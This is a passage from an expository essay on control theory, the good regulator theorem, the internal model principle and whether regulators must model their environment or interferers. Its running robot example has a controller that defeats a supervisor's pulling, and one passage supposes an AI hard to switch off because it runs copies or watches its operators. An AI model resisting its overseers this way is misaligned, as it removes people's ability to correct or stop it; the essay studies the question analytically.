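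When the push oscillates at 1 radian per second, the controller lets through 11% of it. At √10 radians per second, a cycle of about two seconds, it lets through 100%, while a robot with no controller would let through only 30%. This happens because the robot and its controller together naturally oscillate about once every two seconds, as they did after the constant push, and pushing in time with that oscillation builds up the motion.

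The remedy is to give the controller a part that can produce the same rhythm. Add two more stored numbers, p and q, with

p′ = q,  q′ = −10p + x,  u = −10z − 10q

When x = 0, p and q go on rising and falling at √10 radians per second, like a pendulum without friction. Any remaining error at that frequency adjusts the size and timing of this oscillation until −10q cancels the push exactly. The leftover motion fades in about half a minute. This is how much of each push gets through:

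| Push | No control | Proportional | Integral | Integral plus oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 rad/s | 71% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 2 rad/s | 45% | 10% | 32% | 95% |
| √10 rad/s | 30% | 10% | 100% | 0 |

The oscillator removes the push it was built for but lets through about three times as much of a push at 2 radians per second. Proportional control reduces all four pushes fairly well but cancels none of them.

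### The internal model principle

The oscillator is an example of the internal model principle, which B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. To cancel a persistent disturbance exactly, and to keep doing so when the details of the system change slightly, a controller must contain a generator of that kind of signal. A controller that senses only the error receives no input once the error is zero, yet it must keep producing the force that cancels the disturbance, so it has to generate the signal itself.

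Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains that feedback alone must amplify the error strongly to make its final value small, while feedback with an internal model brings it to exactly zero with moderate amplification. The generator of a constant disturbance simply holds its value, so the *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) put an integrator in the controller. In terms of frequency, the integrator amplifies a constant error infinitely, and the oscillator does the same to an error at √10 radians per second. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* derives the principle this way, by showing that the signal must appear as a factor in the controller's mathematical description.

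Wonham also gives a version that doesn't require linear equations like the robot's. It divides the world into the controller, the "plant" (the thing under control, here the robot) and the "exosystem", the outside source of the disturbance. It rests on four assumptions:

- Everything eventually settles into a pattern that depends only on the exosystem.
- That pattern contains no error.
- While there is no error, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
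- Any two exosystem states that count as different lead to different sequences of controller states.

Harwood gives a short proof in another post, *The Internal Model Principle*. Suppose two different exosystem states occurred with the same controller state. With no error to respond to, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases, forever. The last assumption rules this out. Each exosystem state must therefore have its own controller state, and the controller's states must change in step with the exosystem's.

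The controller must therefore contain a disturbance model, which describes the kind of signal but not its source or exact course. *A New Approach to Adaptive Nonlinear Regulation* explains that an internal model covers every signal that one fixed generator can produce. The robot's oscillator can cancel a push of any strength and timing, as long as the push repeats at √10 radians per second. It would do so in the same way whether the push came from a person rocking the robot or from an unbalanced wheel.

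If the generator is slightly wrong, the cancellation is no longer exact. A push at 3 radians per second instead of √10 gets past the oscillator at about 3% of its strength. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) says engineers still usually assume they know the generator in advance, and it leaves learning an unknown one from data to future work.

The principle also applies more narrowly than its name suggests. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, note that for linear systems an internal model is necessary and sufficient. But they also show that for some problems with broader kinds of uncertainty, no smooth controller with finitely many stored numbers achieves exact cancellation. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) adds that its condition may be too strong when the only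 task is to reject disturbances, with no changing target to follow. For example, if the plant already blocks pushes at some frequency, the controller doesn't need to generate them. In *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood points out that a controller running without input can't stay synchronized with a disturbance that contains any randomness.

The internal model principle also does not cover the thermostat from the start of the discussion. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that a simple on/off thermostat has no integrator and never holds a temperature exactly. It lets the room cool a little, heats it a little too much, and repeats. The thermostat is therefore not a counterexample to the principle, but it shows that a regulator can be good enough for daily life without meeting the principle's standard of perfect regulation.

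### Is an internal generator really a model?

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that the principle uses "model" too loosely to support claims about minds. Thobani's example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The spring's length matches the height of the ground under the wheel, and with suitable definitions the bicycle meets all of Wonham's conditions. But the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it, and nobody could use it to predict the height of the ground ahead. Requiring the controller to run on its own would tighten the principle, but not enough. Harwood imagines one clock in Aberystwyth and another in Brighton. Their states match perfectly, but moving the hands of one has no effect on the other, and neither controls anything.

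Thobani suggests that in a real model, some variables must serve as predictions that an agent uses to guide its behavior. The robot's oscillator comes closer to this than the clocks do. The value of q sets the motor's force, and the oscillation continues when the error is zero, which cancels the push only if the push continues in the same rhythm. Whether that counts as a prediction depends on how strictly one defines the word. A Bayesian reading of the principle treats the stored state as a belief about the disturbance. By any of these standards, the oscillator represents only a rhythm, which is far less than most people mean when they say that a brain must model its world.

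### An interferer who reacts

The principle assumes that the disturbance evolves independently of the controller and plant. Wonham compares the exosystem, which generates the disturbance, to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an "attentive but passive audience". Ruffini states the same condition by requiring that the exosystem receive no feedback from the controller. A supervisor who watches the robot and adjusts to what it does breaks this condition, but adjusting doesn't always help the supervisor.

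Suppose the supervisor wants the robot to go 5 centimeters per second slower than its set speed. The supervisor pulls back on a strap, and pulls harder the further the robot's speed is above that target, so that d = −2(x + 5). If the motor did not respond, this would slow the robot by about 3.3 centimeters per second. With integral control, the robot returns to its set speed and z settles at −1, just as it would against a constant backward pull of 10. The supervisor's pull depends on the robot's speed, but it equals −2x − 10, where the −2x acts like extra drag and the −10 is constant.

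Now suppose the supervisor keeps pulling harder for as long as the robot is too fast, with d′ = −10(x + 5). The supervisor is then a second integral controller, with a target 5 below the set speed. The robot settles at 2.5 below its set speed, halfway between the two targets, while the motor and the supervisor each add 25 units of force every second in opposite directions. In practice this ends when one of them reaches its maximum force.

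The robot can break this deadlock without any information about the supervisor. It needs a second running total, y, which adds up z, so that y′ = z and u = −10z − 5y. This is the internal model for a push that grows steadily, and it returns the robot to exactly its set speed, as long as the motor can keep increasing its force. The same controller would work if the pull came from a tank slowly filling with water.

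A supervisor who changes tactics is harder to deal with. If the robot has the oscillator from the earlier example, rocking it every two seconds no longer works, but the supervisor can switch to 2 radians per second, where 95% of the push gets through. The robot's designers could add another oscillator, but no finite set of them covers every frequency. The supervisor can also leave the motor alone and tamper with the sensor, and a regulator that senses only its own error has no protection against that. In another of Kennaway's exercises, someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, and the thermostat stays at its set temperature while the room gets colder.

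These cases show that the principle's guarantee can fail against an interferer that reacts, but not that the only remedy is to model the interferer. A stronger motor, a second sensor or plain proportional control might be enough. A separate theory of worst-case play provides guarantees against an opponent who always picks the most damaging push.

### The range of disturbances

The motor's maximum force limits how large a push the controller can cancel, whatever the controller stores. If the motor can push with at most 8 units, a constant outside push of 10 leaves the robot at x = 2. The controller's running total then keeps growing, even though the motor can't push any harder. After the outside push ends, the motor keeps pushing the wrong way until the total comes back down.

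Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he showed with the game of rows and columns, sets a related limit. Suppose the push can be any whole number from −10 to 10, which makes 21 possibilities, and the motor has only three settings, −7, 0 and 7. With a fixed motor setting, the speed settles at x = d + u. The best the robot can do is bring x within the range from −3 to 3, which is seven different outcomes, a third of 21. If all the pushes are equally likely, one can write this in bits:

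H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Here H(D) is log₂ 21, or about 4.39 bits, and H(R) is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The entropy of the outcome is therefore at least 2.81 bits. To hold x at zero against every push, the motor would need 21 settings. As in the game, the limit applies only if different pushes lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, so it would not apply if a barrier stopped all the pushes.

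The regulator has to match the range of disturbances, however many people cause them. The motor needs only one response to a hundred people who always push with a force of 10, but it needs 21 responses to one person who can push in 21 different ways.

### Which model each regulator needs

The examples require different amounts of information:

| Regulator and task | What it must contain | Kind of model |
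|---|---|---|
| Thermostat or proportional control, keeping the error small | Which direction of action reduces the error | Effect model |
| Pressure sensor, cancelling a push as it arrives | How much motor force offsets a given reading | Precise effect model |
| Integral control, removing the error from a constant push | The direction of correction and a store that holds its value | Effect model and the simplest disturbance model |
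| Oscillator, removing a rhythmic push | The frequency of the push | Disturbance model |
| Two running totals, against a supervisor who steadily pulls harder | A generator of steadily growing pushes | Disturbance model |
| *E. coli*, adapting to a constant chemical level | A store that adds up the error | Effect model and the simplest disturbance model |

None of them needs an interferer model, including the two that hold their course while a person tries to change it.

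## When a regulator must store what it has learned

The robot's motor controller had to store something about a push because it had to keep cancelling the push after the error was gone. A regulator may also have to store information that arrives well before the decision that depends on it. Wentworth proved a theorem about this kind of delay in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He reached it in two steps, first letting the regulator see only part of the system's state and then giving it a memory.

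A variant of the delivery robot fits both steps. The supervisor now shuts exactly one of the two gates every morning. The robot can't see the gates, but it can see where in the yard the supervisor has parked a van. The van is equally likely to be at the north end, in the middle or at the south end. The probability that the north gate is shut is 0.8 when the van is at the north end, 0.6 when it is in the middle and 0.2 when it is at the south end.

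### Acting on incomplete information

Wentworth makes the regulator's policy depend on its observations, X, instead of on the true state, S. Wentworth also judges the regulator by high expected utility instead of low entropy. If a punctual parcel scores 1 and a late one scores 0, the robot's expected utility is the probability that the parcel is on time.

Expected utility is an average over mornings, so the robot can find the best route for each position of the van separately. With the van at the north end, the south route is open with probability 0.8, so the robot should go south. With the van in the middle, it should also go south, which succeeds with probability 0.6. With the van at the south end, it should go north. The van's position affects this calculation only through the posterior, P(S | X).

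Suppose that a padlock missing from the depot's key rack also makes it 80% likely that the north gate is shut. The robot then faces the same choice as when the van is at the north end. If two routes were equally good, it could take one after seeing the van and the other after noticing the missing padlock, without doing any worse. Wentworth treats that as unnecessary complexity, like the surplus coin tosses in the 1970 proof. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts as if it calculated the posterior and chose an action from that alone. When X reveals S completely, the action depends only on S, which is the 1970 conclusion.

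### The same result for entropy

Wentworth was not sure whether this result also holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy, because such a regulator can't choose its action for one observation without considering the others. For example, when the robot earned a perfect score by staying in the depot, delivering and staying were equally predictable on the one morning in four when a route was open. Staying scored better only because the parcel was late on the other three mornings.

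In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proved that the result holds anyway. Take a regulator that, after some observation x, chooses action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise, and keep its behavior after every other observation fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always chose r₁ after x, and B the distribution if it always chose r₂. The actual distribution is then a mixture of the two, and mixing never gives less entropy than the matching average of the separate entropies:

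H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B)

For q strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only if A and B are the same distribution. If they differ, always choosing r₁ therefore beats any mixture when A has the lower entropy, and always choosing r₂ does when B has the lower entropy. If their entropies are equal, either pure choice beats a mixture. If A and B are identical, q makes no difference, so the randomness is unnecessary.

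Suppose the robot takes the likelier route when the van is at either end. If it always goes south when the van is in the middle, it is on time on 73.3% of all mornings, and the entropy is 0.837 bits. If it always goes north on those mornings, the entropy is 0.918 bits. Tossing a coin to choose between north and south gives 0.881 bits, which is worse than always going south and slightly worse than the average of the two fixed choices, 0.877.

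The same argument applies when two observations lead to the same posterior. If the robot went south after seeing the van at the north end and north after noticing the missing padlock, it would get the same outcomes as a robot that saw a single clue and chose its route at random. Always taking one of the two routes would do at least as well.

Harwood's proof also handles the case where the 1970 lemma failed, in which seeing the van left either gate equally likely to be the shut one. The proof requires only that both actions give the same distribution of outcomes after that observation, which they do. It also allows the same state and action to lead to different outcomes, as when the robot occasionally has a flat tire. It does not solve the older problem that a robot that is reliably late counts as good.

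Harwood calls both results behavioral rather than structural. They constrain how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, but not how it produces those outputs internally. For example, a robot that looked up its route in a stored table would satisfy both theorems without storing or calculating a probability. The distinction matters for the agent-like structure problem, which asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one.

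### Adding a memory

To get a structural result, Wentworth added a memory. The regulator observes X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. Later it receives a second input, Y, and chooses its action from M and Y alone. Y determines the regulator's task, which Wentworth calls a "game".

Suppose the van drives off before the parcel is ready, so the robot has to rely on what it stored. When it collects the parcel, it also learns the condition of the tunnel that bypasses both gates. On some days the tunnel is open and always works. On others it is closed, or it is unreliable and gets the parcel there on time in 70% of cases. These are the best choices, with the chance of being on time:

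| Van's position | Probability that the north gate is shut | Tunnel open | Tunnel closed | Tunnel unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North end | 0.8 | tunnel (1.0) | south (0.8) | south (0.8) |
| Middle | 0.6 | tunnel (1.0) | south (0.6) | tunnel (0.7) |
| South end | 0.2 | tunnel (1.0) | north (0.8) | north (0.8) |

If the tunnel is open every day, the robot can forget where the van was, and M needs only one value, which is the same as having no memory. If the tunnel is closed on some days, M needs two values, one for "south end" and one for "anywhere else". If there are also days when the tunnel is unreliable, M needs three, because on those days the tunnel is the best choice if the van was in the middle but not if it was at the north end. The three memories hold 0, 0.918 and 1.585 bits. The supervisor's habits and the robot's view of the yard are the same in all three cases, and only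 the later choices differ.

### Why the memory must match the posterior

Wentworth's theorem, often called the Gooder Regulator theorem, generalizes the example. If M holds as little information as optimal play allows, and the tasks are varied enough, then for any two observations x and x′

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′)

"Varied enough" means that whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, their optimal actions differ for at least one value of Y. For simplicity, Wentworth also assumes there is only one optimal policy.

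Suppose first that x and x′ lead to the same posterior. The regulator then faces the same problem after either of them, whatever Y turns out to be, so its best actions are the same. If M distinguished x from x′, it would hold information that the regulator never uses, so it would not be as small as possible. The robot therefore must not store whether it saw a van at the north end or noticed a missing padlock.

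Suppose that x and x′ lead to different posteriors. Then for some value of Y, the two observations require different actions. But X can affect the action only through M. If M were the same in both cases, the regulator would act the same way, and its action would not be optimal in at least one of them. In the example, the robot needs different values of M for "north end" and "middle" because some days are unreliable.

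The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The regulator makes the decisions that maximize expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
- The later input can select from enough different tasks to make every difference between posteriors matter.

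The example shows what the second and third conditions contribute. If the van stayed in the yard until the robot left, the robot could look at it again. If the robot had no need to save memory, it could keep a photograph of the yard. The photograph would still distinguish the three positions, since the argument about different posteriors doesn't depend on saving memory. But it would also record the weather and the color of the van, and the robot could store it without working anything out from it. The need to save memory rules out a plain copy of the data, which few people would call a model.

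### The memory and the rest of the regulator

Wentworth concluded that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". One commenter on the post objected that this was too strong, because M only has to distinguish the same cases as the posterior does. The robot's memory could hold the labels 1, 2 and 3 instead of the probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If the true probabilities were 0.9, 0.65 and 0.1, the best choices in the table would stay the same, so the same robot would still be optimal.

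The commenter proposed instead that the regulator as a whole has to encode the posterior, through M together with the rule that turns M and Y into actions. This is true if the tasks are varied enough. Suppose the tunnel's reliability could take any value from 0 to 1. After seeing the van at the north end, an optimal robot would prefer the tunnel if its reliability was above 0.8 and the south route if it was below. An observer could learn the 0.8 from the point where the robot switched. *What Capable Agents Must Know* contains a general result of this kind. An agent that always bets on the likelier outcome reveals only which outcome is likelier. If it has to choose between such a bet and lotteries with a range of known odds, its choices reveal the probability itself.

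On either reading, M is an internal representation in the sense used here, since it carries information about the gates and changes the robot's route. Neither the 1970 theorem nor its behavioral repairs can establish this. But the present theorem assumes a memory through which all the earlier information has to pass. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth explains that the theorem assumes the agent's parts follow the causal diagram, and then justifies calling one of them the model. To apply the theorem to a real system, someone would first have to find such a part. Another commenter suggested looking for whatever a system keeps unchanged between receiving the early information and acting on it.

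### When facts about the supervisor matter

S can include any hidden fact that affects the outcome, such as a fact about the supervisor. Suppose two supervisors, Ana and Ben, take turns on duty and shut the gates with the same probabilities. The robot can tell in the morning which of them is on duty. As long as it can only choose between the two routes and the tunnel, its best action doesn't depend on who is on duty, so the smallest memory doesn't include that fact.

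The example can also include days when the tunnel is closed but the robot can radio the supervisor on duty to ask for the shut gate to be opened. Ana agrees nine times in ten, and Ben once in ten. With Ana on duty, the robot should ask, because a 0.9 chance beats either route. With Ben on duty, it should take the likelier route. M now has to distinguish six cases, one for each combination of supervisor and van position, so the theorem requires the robot to store a fact about how a person responds.

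Even so, the stored fact could contain very little detail. If Ana and Ben were automatic locks, one responding to the radio nine times in ten and the other once in ten, the same six labels would be enough. The theorem determines which cases M must distinguish, but the labels in M need not describe a person who hears a request and decides whether to grant it.

The same rule applies to the supervisor's aims. A robot scored only for punctuality would take the detour whatever the supervisor's reason for shutting the gate, so the smallest memory would leave the reason out. But if completing a delivery that the supervisor wanted to stop counted as a failure, the reason would change the best action, and a robot that learned it in the morning would have to remember it. In this example, deferring to the supervisor requires more information about the supervisor than getting around the gate does.

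Like the 1970 theorem, the proof assumes fixed probabilities, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who adapts to the robot. It also treats Y as unrelated to S and X. That would be wrong if the supervisor closed the tunnel mainly on days when the north gate was shut, because the closed tunnel would then be a second clue about the gates.

### How closely training meets the conditions

Wentworth's readers soon applied the theorem to neural networks. In one version, X is the training data, M is the network's weights, Y is a new input, and S is what the network has to predict. After training, the network no longer has the data and must answer from its weights. The new inputs matter because without them the weights could hold a fixed list of answers.

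Another commenter described how training might produce such a memory. Parts of a large network that happen to make near-optimal decisions would gain influence, and these parts would store a compressed version of the data for later use. The commenter concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. But they also doubted that any training set is varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter, and expected networks to store only what has affected their performance so far. Wentworth called the sketch basically correct and thought the theorem would apply to most network designs in use, though someone would have to match the parts of each design to the diagram.

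The requirement of optimality is a larger obstacle than this exchange suggests. If the three kinds of day are equally common, the robot is on time on 75 days in 90 with a three-value memory and on 74 with the best two-value memory, which merges "north end" and "middle". If only one day in a hundred were unreliable, the merger would make one more parcel late every 3,000 days. Training would favor keeping the third value only if it were sensitive to a difference that small. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth defended the study of ideal agents as a limiting case that real ones approach. That is a reasonable way to find out what to look for, but it doesn't show how much a slightly suboptimal regulator can leave out. Later theorems, including those in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, address this by starting from a bound on regret.

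Ordinary training doesn't obviously meet the condition on memory either. Usually, a network's memory has a fixed size and training doesn't penalize each bit used, so the network may keep information it doesn't need. This affects only the claim that M contains nothing beyond the posterior. A network that decided optimally across varied tasks would still have to keep the distinctions that mattered to its decisions.

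An older experiment suggests that training can discard some irrelevant information without an explicit penalty for using memory. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks that carry a memory, called a hidden state, from one moment to the next. In one task, an agent in a T-shaped maze sees a sign at the start and has to remember it until it reaches the junction. The researchers knew the rules of each environment, so they could calculate or approximate the correct posterior and estimate how much information the hidden state carried about it. During training, this amount rose for variables that mattered to the task and fell for variables that didn't. Networks that reached higher values for the relevant variables tended to perform better.

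This result agrees with the theorem, but it is a looser test than it may seem. Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks to predict how much reward each action would bring, which takes more information than picking the best action. When the tunnel is closed, for instance, the delivery robot should go south whether the van was at the north end or in the middle. But to predict its chance of success, the robot would need to remember where the van was, because the chance is 0.8 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Their networks may therefore store some information only because they were trained to predict rewards accurately, which Wentworth's theorem doesn't require.

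## Beliefs an observer can attribute to any regulator

Wentworth's theorem covers only regulators with a particular kind of memory. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covered every good regulator, including the simple robots of artificial life research, which perform tasks with no apparent model of anything. To get one, they changed what it means to have a model. In their theorem, an observer attributes beliefs to the regulator, and they proved that the observer can always do this consistently.

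### The agent and its environment

Virgo and colleagues describe the regulator, which they call the agent, and its environment as two machines that run in steps. The agent has a set X of internal states. A function r turns its current state into an action, and a function u turns its current state and a sensor reading into its next state. The environment has a set Y of states and a single function, e, which takes the environment's state and the agent's action and gives the environment's next state and the sensor reading. In each step the agent acts, the environment responds and the agent updates:

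(y′, s) = e(y, r(x)),  x′ = u(x, s)

Suppose a guard protects a machine in a room with an east door and a west door. An intruder tries one door at a time. If the guard is standing there, the intruder picks a door again, perhaps the same one. If not, the intruder takes the machine. The guard has two states, "east" and "west", and blocks the door of that name. After each failed attempt, the guard sees which door the intruder goes to next and moves there. Because the guard and the environment are modeled as deterministic machines, the environment's state has to include the intruder's whole plan, an ordered list of doors to try, but the guard sees only the next door on the list.

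The *good set*, G, contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. For the guard, these are the combinations in which the machine is still in the room. G can also describe a target for the agent's own state, such as an animal's body temperature.

A system that is in G now may later leave it. For example, if the guard is at the east door and the intruder is at the west door, the machine is still in the room but about to disappear. The definition of success therefore uses a second set, the *regulating set* R, which is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once inside. An agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists. For the guard, R can be all the combinations in which the machine is in the room and the guard is at the next door on the list.

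This standard is lenient because R can consist of a single starting point. Suppose the guard is asleep and one possible plan is that nobody ever comes. Then "guard asleep, nobody coming" is a regulating set by itself, so the sleeping guard is a good regulator.

### How the beliefs arise

The belief that an observer attributes to the agent in state x is the set of environment states that go with x in R:

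ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the guard is at the east door, its attributed belief is that the machine is in the room and the intruder's list starts with "east", with no restriction on the rest of the list. The sleeping guard's attributed belief is that nobody will ever come.

These beliefs should also change sensibly. Someone who knew that the environment was in a set B, took action a and received the reading s would keep only the next states that fit:

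update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}

Consistency requires the agent's next belief to contain all of these states. It may contain more, which amounts to forgetting. If the guard notices that the intruder is wearing a red coat but has no internal state that records the color, the guard's next belief covers intruders in coats of any color.

To prove consistency, suppose y is in ψ(x), so (x, y) is in R. The system never leaves R, so the next combination, (x′, y′), is also in R, and y′ is therefore in ψ(x′). This holds for every y in ψ(x), so the belief never excludes an environment state that is still possible. The argument also works in reverse, so if the beliefs are consistent, the system never leaves R.

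Similarly, the goal attributed to the agent in state x is that the environment be in one of the states paired with x in G. Since R is a subset of G, every environment state consistent with the agent's belief also satisfies its goal. The observer can therefore describe the agent as believing that its goal is met, and as acting so that it will still be met at the next step. An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it this way, using the environment itself as the agent's model.

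This result, unlike the 1970 theorem and the internal model principle, covers an interferer who reacts to the agent, because e takes the agent's action as an input. The intruder could follow a strategy such as "try the east door until the guard has blocked it three times, then run to the west door". The guard would still succeed, because the guard always sees the next door in time. The proof requires a deterministic system, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to probabilities is not straightforward.

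### The doorstop and the detective

The doorstop's only belief is the set R, which might contain every state in which the door is open and nobody will ever push hard enough to move the doorstop. R could be complicated, involving the weather and everyone in the building. But the belief never changes, so Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They accept that their theorem, unlike Conant and Ashby's reading of the original, gives designers no reason to start by building a model.

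In a small version of their contrasting example, the detective, the culprit is the butler, the cook or the gardener. The detective's state is the list of remaining suspects, each clue correctly clears one person, and the goal is never to accuse anyone innocent. R contains every combination of culprit and list in which the culprit is on the list. The formula agrees with common sense about what the detective believes. When the list is "butler, cook", the attributed belief is that one of those two did it, and a clue that clears the butler changes the belief to "the cook did it".

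Virgo and colleagues argue that the detective's model is not trivial because the detective is highly "intertwined" with the environment, but they do not define the term.

### A bolted-down machine and a guard

Now suppose the machine has no guard but is bolted to the floor so firmly that people cannot move it. Like the doorstop, it has one state and one belief, that the bolts are holding. Its attributed model is the whole environment, including the people and whatever they know and want. An observer may therefore credit the bolted-down machine with a complete interferer model, just as with the guard. All the detail in that model comes from the observer's description of the people.

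The theorem applies to any environment in which the agent would succeed, even if the agent is not in it. The same machine therefore also has a model of a children's party and of an earthquake too weak to break the bolts.

This is why the theorem cannot show which of the two an AI resembles. An AI might be hard to switch off because copies of it run in many places, which is like having bolts, or because it watches its operators and responds to what they do, as the guard does. Under the theorem, an observer can attribute beliefs about the operators to either AI. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out how the AI's internal states change and how those states affect its actions.

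### What "intertwined" would have to mean

Whether an agent's attributed beliefs change along with its surroundings depends on which regulating set the observer picks, so a definition of "intertwined" based on such changes would depend on that choice too. Suppose the bolted-down machine has a camera that registers which door the intruder is at. In the largest regulating set, every camera state is paired with every plan, because the bolts hold anyway. The observer could also pick a smaller set, in which the camera state "east" is paired only with plans that start at the east door. The system never leaves that set either, and under it the machine's attributed beliefs change as the intruder moves between doors.

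| Regulator | Beliefs from the largest regulating set | Beliefs from a smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| Bolted-down machine | The bolts are holding | One unchanging belief, perhaps a narrower one |
| Bolted-down machine with a camera | The bolts are holding, whatever the camera registers | The bolts are holding and the intruder is at the door on camera |
| Guard | The intruder is at the guard's door | The same, perhaps with more detail |

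The largest regulating set is therefore a better test. A guard at the wrong door loses the machine, so even the largest set ties each of the guard's states to one door. A definition of "intertwined" along these lines would require that the agent's success depend on its state matching the environment's, and that the agent's sensors maintain the match. Without the sensor requirement, the definition would include a guard who walks back and forth on a fixed schedule and happens to be in step with the intruder.

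Even an intertwined guard may track only a position. If a thief and a mover sent by the machine's owner both start at the east door, the guard's belief is the same in both cases. The guard would respond in the same way to a ball that rolled against the doors. It needs a model of the interferer only if facts about the people affect whether it succeeds. Suppose the guard crosses the room slowly, and some intruders pretend to try one door to draw it away from the other. To stop both kinds of intruder, the guard must stay put for the bluffers and move for the rest, so its states have to distinguish them.

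*True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), describes a similar requirement. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so little ties its states to heat. If engineers let it see people shivering, gave it some facts about geography and enabled it to buy fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs with each addition. Dennett called the result a "two-way constraint of growing specificity" between device and environment. By this standard, an AI would have a model of the interferer if its internal states worked properly only for dealing with people.

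### Whether the model belongs to the system

Taking what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires make sensible. The alternatives are to predict its behavior from its physical makeup or from what its designer built it to do. In one of Dennett's examples, a lectern believes that it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, so it stays put. The prediction is correct but useless, since everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and the same is true of the bolted-down machine.

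Dennett argued that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that its success is an objective matter. *Real Patterns* explains what makes a pattern objective, using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of stripes with a few stray dots, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. This view lies between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation.

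Virgo and colleagues take a similar position. The observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. But once the observer has chosen, whether the system ever leaves R is a testable fact about its dynamics. In that sense, they say, the patterns are "real". This is a good reply to the worry that an observer could attribute any belief at all, because an observer who attributes the wrong belief to the guard can be proved wrong. It does not answer the objection that such attributions are trivial, since it is also a testable fact that the bolts hold.

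Dennett's standard does better on that point. If the intruder picks doors at random 900 times, a record of the guard's positions takes about 900 bits. Someone who already has the intruder's list can replace that record with the rule "the guard goes where the intruder goes". The bolted-down machine's record is just "stayed put" 900 times, which is already short, so mentioning the people doesn't shorten it. However, the guard's rule doesn't mention beliefs, so the shorter description shows only that the guard tracks the intruder, not that the guard has beliefs about the intruder.

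Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist criterion, that a short program should be able to compute the interpretation from the physical system. A short program can compute the intruder's position from the guard's, but no program can compute it from a machine that has only one state.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but not how it works inside. They prove that such an observer can interpret every system, regulator or not, as acting on beliefs and a goal. The interpretation may be trivial, as when the goal is something that will happen whatever the system does. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets a stricter test, which requires the system's internal states to change as beliefs should and its actions to be the best ones given those beliefs and a stated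 goal. Even so, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

### A Bayesian reading of the internal model principle

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that the principle's models also correspond to beliefs an observer can attribute to the controller, even though the principle seems to put a model inside the controller without needing an observer. Their version keeps Wonham's assumptions that the environment evolves independently, that the system ends up on target, and that the controller then runs without input. It also lets the controller observe the plant's full state.

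These assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. "Model" here means a simplified version whose states change in step with the original. Showing that the controller models the environment alone also requires the assumption that each environment state that occurs while the system is on target corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to motivate. They also consider it a strong assumption that the controller runs without input. A controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin of error must keep reacting to the noise, so it does not meet that assumption.

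Their definition of a model also has trivial cases. For example, a clock counts as a model of the pair "clock and weather" because it is a simplified version of that pair, even though it carries no information about the weather.

Baltieri and colleagues derive beliefs by inverting the model, so the belief for a given controller state is the set of environment states that the model pairs with it. Suppose someone tries the east and west doors alternately. A guard switches doors each time without looking, and adjusts only if a door opens. The guard at the east door believes the next attempt will be there. This belief changes each time the guard switches doors, but no observation affects it while the guard is succeeding. Beliefs for different controller states never overlap, because each environment state belongs to only one of them.

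The detective's beliefs differ in both respects. Clues change them, and the lists "butler, cook" and "cook, gardener" overlap. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorist's internal model is a special case of a more general idea. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues requires none of the principle's assumptions, so it can apply to both the detective and a guard whose intruder reacts, but it also applies to the doorstop.

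### Information shared by the regulator and the world

Ruffini takes a different approach in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, which measures how much information a regulator and its world have in common. It treats them as two computer programs, R and W, that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a record of the outcome. The complexity K of anything is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A regulator is good if the record is simpler with the regulator on than with it off, when it sends only a fixed signal. The difference in complexity is Δ. The regulator contains a model of the world if describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

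M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

Ruffini then proves a limit on the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the record:

P(W, R | record) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

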